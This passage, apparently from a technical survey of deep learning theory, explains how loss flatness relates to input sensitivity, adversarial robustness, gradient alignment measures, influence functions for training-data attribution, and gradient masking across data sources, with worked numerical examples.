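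So far the inequality covers only the training inputs. Ma and Ying extend it to nearby inputs by using the first layer again. Moving the input from x to x′ has the same effect on the later layers as changing W₁ by at most ‖W₁‖·‖x′ − x‖/‖x‖. If the output gradients stay moderate for all weight changes up to this size, the input gradients stay moderate in a region around x. The network then gives a new example in this region nearly the same output as the training example, and that output is nearly right if the target function is also smooth.

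This leads to a generalisation bound, but the bound requires most new examples to lie close to a training example. Covering a unit square with a grid of spacing 0.1 takes about 100 examples, whereas covering a ten-dimensional unit cube takes about ten billion. The bound is therefore useful only if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, which Ma and Ying consider common in practice.

### Volume and sensitivity

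*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) argues that the inequality alone can't explain Ma and Ying's correlations, because the factor in front of the trace varies too much between networks. The paper replaces the smallest input length with an average over the inputs, allows several outputs, and studies two properties of the input Jacobian.

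The first property is the maximum local sensitivity, the Jacobian's largest singular value averaged over the inputs. It measures how far the output can move for a small input change of a given size. The second is the local volumetric ratio, the product of all the singular values, which measures how much the network shrinks or expands a small volume around an input. If a network with two outputs has singular values 2 and 0.1 at some input, its sensitivity there is 2 and its volumetric ratio is 0.2, so it shrinks the volume even though it magnifies changes in one direction.

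Chen and colleagues derive upper limits on both from the Hessian trace, which they call sharpness. With ten outputs, the limit on the volumetric ratio is proportional to the fifth power of the trace, so halving the trace lowers the limit by a factor of 32. The limit is usually loose because it is close to the true ratio only when the singular values are nearly equal.

They also add up the sensitivity of the final output to the input of every layer, which gives a measure that depends less on the first layer. They trained 100 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, with different learning rates, batch sizes and initial weights. The ordinary sensitivity was sometimes negatively correlated with its upper limit even though it was positively correlated with the trace, so the factor containing the first-layer weights must have reversed the relationship. The sum over all layers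 was always positively correlated with its limit.

But the sum no longer depends only on the function from input to output. In the two-weight network it is 1 + a, because the output has sensitivity ab = 1 to the input and sensitivity a to the value between the layers. The sum is 2 at (1, 1), 11 at (10, 0.1) and 1.1 at (0.1, 10), even though all three networks compute the same function. A network-wide correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that flatter minima are less sensitive to real inputs.

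More direct evidence comes from VGG11 networks that Chen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. They compared learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and batch sizes of 8, 20 and 32, averaging over five random starts. Once the training loss was very low, the trace, the sensitivity and the volumetric ratio fell together. Higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower values of all three.

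The volume was an exception in the runs with batches of 32, because it kept shrinking after the trace stopped falling at about 50,000 updates. The theory allows this, since the trace only sets an upper limit. In the example with singular values 2 and 0.1, reducing the smaller one to 0.01 makes the volume ten times smaller and leaves the sensitivity at 2. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern on FashionMNIST, though it developed more slowly, and they suspect that some mechanism other than flatness also compresses the volume.

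Chen and colleagues then examined 181 pretrained vision transformers, which are image networks built from the same kind of layers as language models. They used adaptive sharpness, which measures weight changes in proportion to the weights, and adjusted the sensitivity for the size of the input. Lower sharpness generally went with lower sensitivity across these architectures, although MobileViT models and two FastViT models formed separate clusters away from the trend. The correlation was absent when they used the unadjusted measures.

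### Is compression what curvature measures?

Chen and colleagues conclude that "sharpness fundamentally quantifies representation compression rather than generalization directly". In their experiments, the trace followed the compression measures more closely than it followed the generalisation gap, and a lower trace didn't always come with better test accuracy. They also criticise the usual intuition for why flat minima generalise, which assumes that the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but is shifted sideways. Then the loss rises little at a flat minimum and a lot at a sharp one. But if the two surfaces differ in some other way, a flat minimum can have the larger generalisation gap.

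Chen and colleagues are right to separate compression from generalisation. A network that gives every input the same output is perfectly compressed but useless. They use the example of a language model that has to find a fact in a long document. Its answer shouldn't change because of a typo, but it should change if the user asks for a different fact. Poschl (2025) gives a small example in *The Curvature Rate λ*, which measures smoothness by how quickly successive derivatives with respect to the input grow. When more of the training labels for handwritten digits were wrong, the trained networks were smoother by this measure but less accurate.

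Curvature can correlate with compression without measuring it. The trace and the input gradients both contain the signal s, so some correlation between them is almost guaranteed, whereas the generalisation gap also depends on the labels of new examples. But the trace of the two-weight network can be 2 or a million while its sensitivity to the input stays at 1. So the trace is informative about compression mainly among networks whose weights have similar sizes, such as those from a single training run or from runs that differ only in their settings.

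### Relative flatness

Counting only the first layer's share of the trace removes most of the problem with scale. In the two-weight network, this share is a². Multiplying it by the squared first-layer weight, b², gives a²b², which equals the squared input gradient and is 1 at every minimum.

This product is a simple case of relative flatness, a measure that Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, derived for any chosen layer. Let φ(x) be the features that enter the layer, w its weight matrix and g the rest of the network, so that f(x) = g(wφ(x)). If a matrix A changes the features from φ to φ + Aφ, then

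w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ

So changing the features by Aφ has exactly the same effect as changing the weights by wA. With a single feature, raising the feature by 1% is the same as raising its weight by 1%. The equivalent weight change is larger when the weight itself is larger, which is why the curvature has to be multiplied by the squared size of the weights. If w has only one row, the measure is

κ = ‖w‖² · tr H_w

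where H_w is the block of the Hessian for this layer. With several rows, the definition also includes terms for pairs of rows. Despite the name, a low value means a flat minimum.

At a minimum with m features, random feature changes of relative size δ raise the average training loss by about δ²κ/2m, as long as the correct labels stay the same. Petzka and colleagues need further assumptions to get from this rise to the generalisation gap:

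- The training data must be representative, so that small clouds around the training examples' features approximate the real distribution.
- The correct label must stay nearly constant within each cloud.
- The features must keep all the information needed to determine the label, and the labels must contain no noise.

Locally constant labels are plausible for photographs, since a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, but much less plausible in regression. If the right answer is 5x, changing x by 0.1 changes the answer by 0.5, so a network whose output stayed the same would be wrong.

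Petzka and colleagues tested this assumption on artificial data with two classes. When the classes were well separated, relative flatness correlated with the generalisation gap. The correlation weakened as they moved the classes closer together, and it vanished when labels were no longer locally constant. They also trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, to 110 different minima on CIFAR-10. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the gap than did the Hessian trace, the norm of the weights or two other established measures.

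Representative data are harder to guarantee. In the worst case, the bound shrinks as n^(−2/(4+m)), where n is the number of examples and m is the number of features. Halving the bound then takes 128 times as much data with 10 features, and about 4.5 quadrillion times as much with 100. Petzka and colleagues expect real data to behave much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't establish that for a particular dataset.

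### Sharpness and the input Jacobian throughout training

Ma and Ying's inequality requires interpolation and the squared loss, and Petzka and colleagues also assume that training has reached a minimum. In *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023) wanted an explanation that also covers the rest of training and the cross-entropy loss. They propose an ansatz, an assumption they adopt without proof and then test through its consequences. They suggest that, under certain conditions, a larger input Jacobian increases the largest Hessian eigenvalue, and reducing that eigenvalue makes the Jacobian smaller.

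The argument starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix, which largely determines the Hessian's largest eigenvalues. Its non-zero eigenvalues are also those of a tangent kernel adjusted for the curvature of the loss function. This kernel is a sum with one term per layer, and each term contains the Jacobians of all later layers. The input Jacobian is the product of all the layers' Jacobians, so it and the kernel share most of their factors.

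MacDonald and colleagues name three things that can break the connection. The kernel leaves out the first layer's Jacobian, and it includes both the derivatives of each layer with respect to its own weights and the second derivatives of the loss function. In their experiments, for example, moving the training inputs closer together made the Jacobian grow faster without making the minimum sharper, because the derivatives with respect to the weights shrank.

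The second derivatives of the loss help explain Granziol's finding that weight decay produces sharper minima that generalise better. MacDonald and colleagues reproduced this result with ResNet18 and cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. Without weight decay, the network became so confident that the sharpness fell almost to zero, but the input Jacobian and the generalisation gap stayed relatively large. Weight decay kept the weights from growing, which raised the final sharpness but reduced the Jacobian. The Jacobian was therefore a good guide to generalisation in this case, while the curvature was misleading.

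They found much the same with other training techniques. Label smoothing, which replaces the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with less extreme ones, reduced the Jacobian without consistently reducing sharpness. So did mixup, which trains on blends of two examples, and training on artificially altered images. Of the techniques compared, only sharpness-aware minimisation, which explicitly searches for flat regions, also reduced sharpness. Overall, the Jacobian correlated better with the generalisation gap than sharpness did.

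In another exception, MacDonald and colleagues found that larger batches gave a smaller Jacobian but a larger generalisation gap when they trained ResNet18 with the highest constant learning rate. They suggest that the Jacobian changed more between the training examples in these runs, so its values at those examples underestimated the network's sensitivity. Their generalisation bound includes a term for this variation, but they did not measure it, and the explanation remains untested.

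A useful network also cannot be arbitrarily insensitive to its input. If two training inputs are 0.1 apart and their targets differ by 1, any network that fits both must have a slope of at least 10 somewhere between them. A small Jacobian is desirable only among networks that have learned the distinctions in the data.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. If flat minima limit the input gradient, they might also protect against such changes. Ma and Ying prove a version of this for small regions around the training inputs, under the same smoothness condition as before. The size of these regions is important because an attacker can choose the worst direction and keep moving the input along it.

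Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied this with a simplified form of relative flatness for the last layer of a classifier. With cross-entropy, its value for a single example is

‖w‖² · ‖φ(x)‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability the network gives to class j. The last factor is the familiar effect of confidence, which makes the loss look flat whenever the network is almost certain.

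To vary flatness without retraining, they multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. If the last layer has no bias terms, this changes how confident the predictions are but not the predicted class. They then attacked a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 by altering images in 25 small steps, each chosen to raise the loss. With large factors, the loss hardly changed at first and then rose abruptly. Flatter networks had wider regions of nearly constant loss around each image, but these regions were still too small to prevent the attack from changing the predicted class.

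An example with two classes shows why. Suppose an attack lowers the difference between the correct and the wrong logit from 2 to 1 and then to −1. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31 and then to 1.31. If we first multiply the logits by 10, the loss rises from almost zero to only 0.00005 and then to 10. Both versions of the network misclassify the input at the same point, but the scaled one seems far more stable until just before it fails.

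How far an input can move before the network misclassifies it depends on the margin, which is the lead of the correct logit over its closest rival, and on how quickly the margin can change as the input moves. *Neural Expansion*, a 2026 paper on how stable regions form around training examples, gives a lower bound on this distance. Apart from an error term for the network's nonlinearity, the bound is the margin divided by √c·‖W‖·σ, where c is the number of classes, W is the last weight matrix and σ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer. Multiplying W by 10 multiplies both the margin and ‖W‖ by 10, so the bound stays the same.

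Walter and colleagues also measured flatness along the path of a stronger attack. The curvature started fairly low, peaked as the image crossed the decision boundary, and then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. They call the region past the boundary the "Uncanny Valley", because the network there is confidently wrong and the loss is flat. The loss is flat there because the curvature contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 whether the correct class has probability 0.99 or 0.01. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a useful classifier can't be flat everywhere, since it has to respond to the input at the boundaries between classes.

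Even the local guarantee needs correcting. Walter and colleagues bound the rise in the loss by a term proportional to the curvature and a smaller cubic term. They leave out the first-order term on the grounds that the gradient is zero at a minimum. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that only the average gradient has to be zero, so the gradients of single examples can be large as long as they cancel.

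Opazo's counterexample has three copies of the input x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best possible network gives label 1 a probability of ⅔, and the three gradients cancel. Moving the input of a label-1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the maximum rise of 0.000011 given by the published formula.

The error also matters in trained networks. Opazo changed the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in each of five ResNets, in the direction that raised the loss fastest. When the change was 0.1% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term for every image in every network. The missing first-order term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. The first-order term matters most for very small changes, because halving the change halves it but quarters the curvature term.

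Opazo also found that the simplified measure can differ between networks that compute the same function. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can make the measure arbitrarily large. The original relative flatness of Petzka and colleagues doesn't have this problem.

The repaired guarantee is

rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖·‖g‖ + D²‖d‖²/8

where d is the change to the features, g is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. It held for every feature change that Opazo tested. But neither g nor D is a measure of flatness in the weights, and turning the result into a guarantee about images requires a separate limit on how much the earlier layers can magnify a change to the input.

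Flatness has a more promising connection with robustness when the network trains on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. During this training, the loss on attacked training images often keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images starts to rise. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how flat the loss on attacked images is with respect to the weights, taking the scale of the weights into account. Flatter minima of this loss went with better robustness on new images, both across many training methods and within a single run, where flatness declined as overfitting set in. However, this loss is already computed on attacked inputs, so the result doesn't show that a flat minimum of the ordinary loss makes a network robust.

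## How an update on one input changes the loss on others

All the examples in a training set share one set of weights, so a gradient step that lowers the loss on one of them also changes the loss on the rest. If a network takes a step on example i alone, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the loss on example j:

ℓⱼ(w − η∇ℓᵢ) − ℓⱼ(w) ≈ −η ∇ℓᵢ·∇ℓⱼ + ½η² ∇ℓᵢᵀHⱼ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ and ∇ℓⱼ are the per-example gradients, and Hⱼ is the Hessian of the loss on example j alone. The first term lowers the loss on j if the two gradients point in similar directions. The second term depends on how sharply j's loss curves along i's gradient, and positive curvature makes the decrease smaller.

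For example, let ∇ℓᵢ = (1, 0), ∇ℓⱼ = (0.6, 0.8) and η = 0.1. The first term lowers the loss on j by 0.06. If the curvature of j's loss along (1, 0) is c, the second term adds 0.005c, which cancels the gain when c reaches 12. The gain on i disappears only at a curvature of 20, which is the usual limit of 2/η. So the smaller the inner product of an example's gradient with ∇ℓᵢ, the less curvature it takes for the step to raise that example's loss. With η = 0.01 the limit for j rises to 120, so for small steps the inner product usually determines whether the loss on j rises or falls.

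For the squared loss, the inner product of two inputs' loss gradients is the product of their residuals and their tangent kernel entry. Unlike the kernel, it depends on the labels, because the residuals do.

### Measures of gradient alignment

*Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) calls two examples stiff if a small gradient step on one lowers the loss on the other. Sign stiffness is the average sign of ∇ℓᵢ·∇ℓⱼ over pairs of different examples, and cosine stiffness is the average cosine of the angle between the two gradients over the same pairs.

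Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, prefer a measure they call coherence:

α = (squared length of the average gradient) / (average squared length of the gradients)

For small steps, the numerator of coherence is proportional to the fall in average loss from one shared step, and the denominator is proportional to the fall if every example could take its own step with its own copy of the weights. Coherence is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 1/m if m gradients are orthogonal. Chatterjee and Zielinski usually report mα, where α is the coherence, and interpret it as the number of examples that a typical example helps, including itself.

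Two other measures are closely related to coherence. Gradient diversity is the sum of the squared gradient lengths divided by the squared length of the summed gradient, which equals 1/(mα). The gradient signal-to-noise ratio is computed separately for each weight, as the squared mean of the weight's gradient across examples divided by its variance. If the ratio is r, the coherence for that weight is r/(1 + r).

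The measures differ mainly in how they treat the length of a gradient. The table shows each measure for the two gradients from the example above, and again with the second gradient a tenth as long, as it might be once the network has nearly fitted that input.

| Measure | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) and (0.06, 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign stiffness | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine stiffness | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coherence times m | 1.6 | 1.12 |
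| Gradient diversity | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, first weight | 16 | 1.27 |

Coherence also takes less computation, since it needs only two running sums instead of a comparison of every pair of examples. Chatterjee and Zielinski could use samples of 50,000 examples, while Fort and colleagues typically used about 500 images for datasets with ten classes.

### Real and random data

Fort and colleagues trained several networks on four image collections. At the start of training, a step on one image tended to lower the loss on other images of the same class, but not on images of other classes. Stiffness between classes rose as the networks learned. Once overfitting began, stiffness within and between classes fell towards zero, for pairs of validation images as well as pairs of training images. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are divided into groups of five related classes, stiffness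 was higher between classes in the same group, although training did not use the groups.

Some of the early agreement within a class comes from the labels alone. For the last layer's weights, the inner product of two gradients is

(h·h′) × ((p − y)·(p′ − y′))

where h is the last hidden layer's activations, p the predicted probabilities and y the target, with a 1 for the correct class. If an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the second factor is 0.9 for two examples with the same label and −0.1 for two with different labels. Since h·h′ can't be negative after a ReLU, two images with the same label agree in these weights even if the labels are random. Fort and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model BERT on a task with three classes, and found that stiffness started positive within classes and negative between them. The same formula gives these signs,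 with 0.67 and −0.33 as the second factor.

They also measured how far apart two images of a class can be before their stiffness falls to zero. This distance shrank during training, so each update affected a smaller neighbourhood of inputs. Higher learning rates also shortened it, even at the same training loss, but those networks were equally accurate, so a short distance is not a reliable sign of poor generalisation.

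Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50, a large convolutional network, once on ImageNet photographs and once on images of random pixels. On the photographs, mα rose from about 1 to about 40, stayed around 20 while most of the learning happened, and returned to about 1. On the random pixels, it usually stayed below 5. The network fitted both training sets almost perfectly but generalised only from the photographs.

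The contrast was weaker for AlexNet, an older image network. With random pixels mα still reached 40, and the peak for real images was only a little more than twice as high. The last few layers explain the high value on random pixels. In the first layer mα was only about 1, as each image pushed the weights in its own direction. The coherence of a whole network is an average over its layers, weighted by their squared gradient lengths, so it can be high even when one layer is memorising.

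*Coherent Gradients* (2020), the first statement of this theory, predicted that random labels would also lower alignment. Suppose all inputs share a single feature, the model still outputs zero, and the targets should all be 1. If a fraction q of the targets is mistakenly −1, the gradients on those examples reverse and the coherence is (1 − 2q)². With a quarter of the labels wrong, coherence falls from 1 to 0.25. With completely random labels on m examples, it is about 1/m, the same as for orthogonal gradients.

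### Does alignment explain generalisation?

Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that models generalize better when the gradients of different training examples align. They illustrate this with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples. In their "real" dataset, each example has one feature of its own and one that it shares with all the others. All four gradients include the shared feature, so its weight grows four times as fast as the private ones. Training ends with private weights of 0.2 and a shared weight of 0.8, and the model predicts 0.8 for a new example with a target of 1. In the "random" dataset, there is no shared feature. The private weights all grow to 1, and the model fits the training data equally well but predicts 0 for a new example. Their measure of gradient alignment, mα, is 2.5 for the real dataset and 1 for the random one.

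In general, the average gradient is strongest in directions that many examples support, and removing one example hardly changes the movement in those directions. This matters because the expected generalisation gap is exactly the average rise in the loss on a training example when a fresh example replaces it and the network trains again. If one example's absence makes little difference, the gap must be small. (*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) argues that groups of examples with coherent gradients also have more influence along the sharpest direction of the loss.)

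The theory's formal bound on the gap, which Chatterjee and Zielinski call "extremely loose", is too weak to confirm this. The bound depends on coherence, α, through a factor of √(1 − α) at each training step. For ResNet-50, α peaked at only 40/50,000, or 0.0008, which makes the factor just 0.04% smaller than at zero coherence.

Their experiments are more convincing. In one, they split each batch into three parts, averaged the gradients within each part, and updated every weight with the median of the three averages instead of their mean. This weakens gradient directions that come from only a few examples. On ordinary ImageNet, the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 47.15 to 43.34 percentage points. When they replaced half the training images with noise, the gap fell from 77.13 to 25.90 points, and the network learned the real images but not the noise. The network learned nothing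 when all the images were noise.

This is good evidence that memorisation depends on directions with little support, but much weaker evidence that suppressing them improves predictions. In the half-noise case, training accuracy fell from about 100% with the mean to below 50% with the median, so test accuracy was about 23% with the mean and at most 24% with the median. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank almost entirely because the network fit less of the training set.

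Alignment may also explain why networks learn some examples early. Chatterjee and Zielinski sorted ImageNet photographs by how reliably a half-trained ResNet-50 classified them. Easy photographs had higher coherence as a group than hard ones, and a smaller generalisation gap. But when AlexNet trained on a single photograph at a time, the easy ones took an average of 43.12 steps to learn and the hard ones 40.76, which was not a statistically significant difference. So the easy photographs seem easy because of what they share with others.

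The result of any comparison depends on when you measure. In AlexNet's first few steps, each example helped thousands of others even when the images were noise, because all of them were correcting the same poor starting point. After that, coherence rose and fell on both real and random data, which Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute to optimisation rather than generalisation. Some of the fall is automatic, since coherence drops to a tenth of its value if the gradients of 90% of the examples shrink to zero and the rest stay the same. By the end of training, coherence was low on both real and random data, so measuring it only then could not have distinguished the two networks.

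Alignment could also be a result of having learned something general, rather than the cause. A network that has learned what the members of a class have in common gives them similar activations, which lead to similar gradients. Good generalisation also doesn't require alignment, since a very large training set or a short training run can keep the generalisation gap small. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes an earlier paper in which Chatterjee and Zielinski concede that the connection "is complicated".

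### Larger initial weights

Changing the alignment before training is one way to separate cause from effect. In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) did this in networks with two layers of weights and a sine activation function by varying only σ, the standard deviation of the first layer's initial weights. Every network fitted its training images perfectly, but as σ grew, test accuracy fell to chance level.

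They proved that the expected inner product between the hidden activations of two inputs is at most proportional to exp(−σ²d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs. For d = 1, this factor is 0.61 when σ is 1 and 0.011 when σ is 3. With a large σ, the activations of different images are therefore almost orthogonal from the start, and so are the gradients for the last layer. A step on one image then barely changes the loss on another.

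The effect was smaller with ReLU. Scaling up the first layer's weights in a ReLU network only multiplies its outputs by a constant, but this changes the gradient of the loss. When all the logits are near zero, examples of the same class have nearly the same residuals. When the logits are large, the residuals depend on which wrong class has the highest logit, so the gradients for examples of the same class point in different directions.

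Mehta and colleagues measured alignment as the average inner product between gradients of inputs in the same class, divided by the square of their average length. As σ varied, this measure tracked test accuracy well on three image datasets. Gradient diversity uses the same inner products but did not track accuracy well, perhaps because it mixes all the classes together. They also found that shuffling the labels lowered the alignment of the hidden activations.

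In these networks, poor generalisation can't have caused the poor alignment, because the alignment was already poor before training. But when σ is large, the weights hardly move relative to their size, so the network keeps its random features instead of learning better ones. This may worsen both alignment and generalisation. The relationship also didn't hold at very small σ, where reducing the initial weights further no longer improved accuracy.

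### Alignment with the weights

*Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2025) compares each example's negative gradient with the weights, rather than comparing examples with one another. Each example's score is the cosine of the angle between the two, using only the last layer. Gradient-weight alignment is the average score divided by the sum of the scores' excess kurtosis and 1.2. Kurtosis measures how much extreme values dominate a distribution, so a few unusual examples reduce the result.

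They propose stopping training when this measure peaks, which removes the need for a validation set. The test accuracies below are averages over three runs with a vision transformer:

| Training data | Stopping by a 10% validation set | Stopping by gradient-weight alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.10% | 81.57% |
| CIFAR-10, 9% of labels wrong | 78.31% | 78.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 17% of labels wrong | 75.23% | 75.70% |
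| ImageNet | 73.01% | 73.28% |

The differences are mostly smaller than the spread between runs. The networks without a validation set also had more data to train on, which may explain some of the gain. But the measure works about as well as a validation set in these tests and takes only about 2.5 seconds per pass through ImageNet. When Hölzl and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, alignment dipped before it rose, so they had to change the rule to look for the peak after the dip.

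Label noise lowered the alignment, and nearly all the examples with negative scores had wrong labels. The algebra of the last layer explains why. With two classes and no bias terms, the score of one example is exactly

(correct logit − wrong logit) / (√2 · ‖h‖ · ‖W‖)

where W is the last weight matrix. This is the margin, adjusted for the size of the activations and weights. It is negative whenever the network prefers the other class, as it should when the label is wrong. The measure's success is therefore better evidence for the value of margins than for the theory of aligned gradients. Two examples can both have a positive score even if their gradients are orthogonal.

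### Influence functions

Stiffness and coherence describe a single training step. To measure how much an example affected the finished network, one would have to remove it and train again. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

At a minimum, the gradients of all n examples add up to zero. If example i is removed, the others no longer balance, and their average gradient is −∇ℓᵢ/n. One step of Newton's method moves the weights to the approximate new minimum. The loss on example j then changes by

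(1/n) ∇ℓⱼᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

A positive value means that training on example i lowered the loss on example j. If a model estimates the average of 100 numbers, removing one number shifts the estimate by exactly 1/99 of the distance between that number and the average. The formula approximates this shift as 1/100 of the distance.

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ divides each component of the inner product by the curvature in that direction, which can change the sign of the result. Suppose H is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1, and the gradients on two examples are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their inner product is 4 − 1 = 3, so a small gradient step on one example lowers the loss on the other. With the inverse Hessian, the result is 4/10 − 1/0.1 = −9.6, so removing one example would lower the loss on the other. The many other examples keep the weights from moving much along the steep direction when one is removed,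 but a single example can move them a long way along the flat direction.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Measured spectra show that deep networks usually have huge numbers of flat directions and some negative curvature, and training often stops before reaching a minimum. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue. A damping of 0.1 reduces the factor for an eigenvalue of 0.0001 from 10,000 to about 10. The result therefore depends on a constant that the researcher chooses. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that in neural networks the method approximates the "proximal Bregman response function", which comes from a related problem where the altered network has to stay close to the original.

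When a network interpolates its training data under the squared loss, every per-example gradient is zero, so the damped formula gives every training example an influence of zero. This is right if training continues from the current weights after an example is removed, because those weights still fit the remaining examples. But retraining from the start could lead to a different network, and the generalisation gap equals the effect of retraining. The gap can therefore be large even when the formula gives zero influence for every example.

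Even a perfect estimate of how retraining without one example would change a model would have limits. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that the effect of removing one example is very sensitive to the randomness of training and can miss the combined effect of several examples. For example, if a fact appears twice in the data, removing either copy may change nothing, although removing both would erase the fact.

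### Influence in language models

Researchers use influence functions on language models to find the training text behind a given output. They can't invert the full Hessian, so they approximate it. K-FAC, the compressed approximation mentioned earlier, is one common choice. *LoRIF* (2026) uses the Gauss-Newton matrix and points out that storing the gradients is a separate bottleneck. For a model with a billion weights and a million training examples, the gradients would contain a quadrillion numbers.

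Other methods drop the Hessian. TracIn adds up the inner products of gradients at several points in training, multiplied by the learning rate. This sums the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses the cosine between gradients at the end of fine-tuning to look for the examples behind a model's harmful replies. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) instead trains the model towards and away from one of its own outputs, and checks which training examples' losses change. This reversal is reasonable to first order, because ∇ℓᵢ·∇ℓⱼ is the same whichever of the two the model trains on.

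Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether such methods find the text a model learned from. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and trained one model with all the sentences that contained it and one without them, to confirm that the model had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether those sentences had high influence scores. The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. On average the highest-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property, and the results varied with the property, model size and approximation.

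A model can learn from indirect evidence, so this is not necessarily a failure. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai and colleagues on 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Influence methods have a poorer record on facts. In earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues review, a simple word-matching search was better than an influence method at finding text that states a fact. In models with 7 and 35 billion weights, the supporting documents were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

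Two questions can also have similar gradients just because their answers share a format. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and structured text. After they corrected for noise in the individual gradients, the gradients of questions from different benchmarks had a cosine of about 0.4 when the answers had the same kind of format, while those from the same benchmark had a cosine of about zero when the kinds of format differed. This held across eight models with 1 to 13 billion weights.

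Kim and colleagues then looked at the fine-tuning data that LESS, a popular selection method, had chosen for three target benchmarks. For a multiple-choice target, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the full pool. Such examples may well raise the score, but their selection doesn't show that they teach the skill being tested. The experiment used plain gradient similarity, so an accurate inverse Hessian might reduce the problem. The result suggests caution when tracing harmful replies, because examples could score highly for their style rather than their content.

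### Agreement across data sources

Researchers can also compare gradients between whole data sources. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles. In one, red arrows mark the solutions, and in the other a previous owner wrote them in by hand. A learner can do well on both books by following the arrows and the handwriting, but only a learner who understands chess will solve the puzzles in a third. Averaging the gradients from both books doesn't favour understanding chess, because it keeps any direction that helps with either book.

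Parascandolo and colleagues measure how consistent a minimum is by moving the weights within the region where the loss on one source stays low, and finding how much the loss on another source can differ there. The result depends on how similar the sources' Hessians are. Suppose that sources A and B share a minimum with zero loss, where A has a diagonal Hessian with entries 0.05 and 1, and B has one with entries 1 and 0.05. Moving the weights along the first axis until A's loss reaches 0.01 raises B's loss to 0.2. If the Hessians were equal, both losses would be 0.01. This mismatch can't be seen from the Hessian of the combined data, because its diagonal entries are both 0.525, as they would be if each source had that Hessian.

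The geometric mean of A's and B's curvatures, the square root of their product, does reflect the difference between them. It is about 0.22 in each direction, less than half the ordinary average. Near a shared minimum with diagonal Hessians, taking the geometric mean of the sources' gradients, weight by weight, has the same effect as following a loss whose Hessian is the geometric mean of the sources' Hessians. Training then slows down in directions where the sources' curvatures differ.

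The geometric mean is awkward to use because it is zero whenever one source's gradient is zero, and it isn't defined for gradients of opposite sign. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore replace it with the AND-mask, which keeps the ordinary average gradient but sets it to zero for any weight where too few sources have gradients of the same sign. If ten sources have random gradients and all ten signs must match, only one weight in 512 gets an update on average. With the mask, a network could not fit CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and an agent trained to imitate play in a video game did better on new levels.

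The mask is only a rough substitute for matching Hessians. It blocks an update to a weight only when the sources' gradients for that weight have different signs. In the example with A and B, both gradients have the same sign for every weight, wherever the network starts, so the mask blocks nothing despite the difference in curvature. *SAND-mask* (2021) describes further failures of the method and proposes a modified mask.

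## Opposing gradients and the rise of curvature during training

If the loss gradients of two examples point in opposite directions, they cancel in the average gradient, but the curvatures of the two losses still add up. Conflicting examples can therefore make the loss surface very steep on both sides while barely changing the average gradient. The learning rate affects how steep the surface can get before training becomes unstable.

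### The stability limit

Suppose the loss is ½λx², with its minimum at x = 0. The gradient is λx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

x_new = x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

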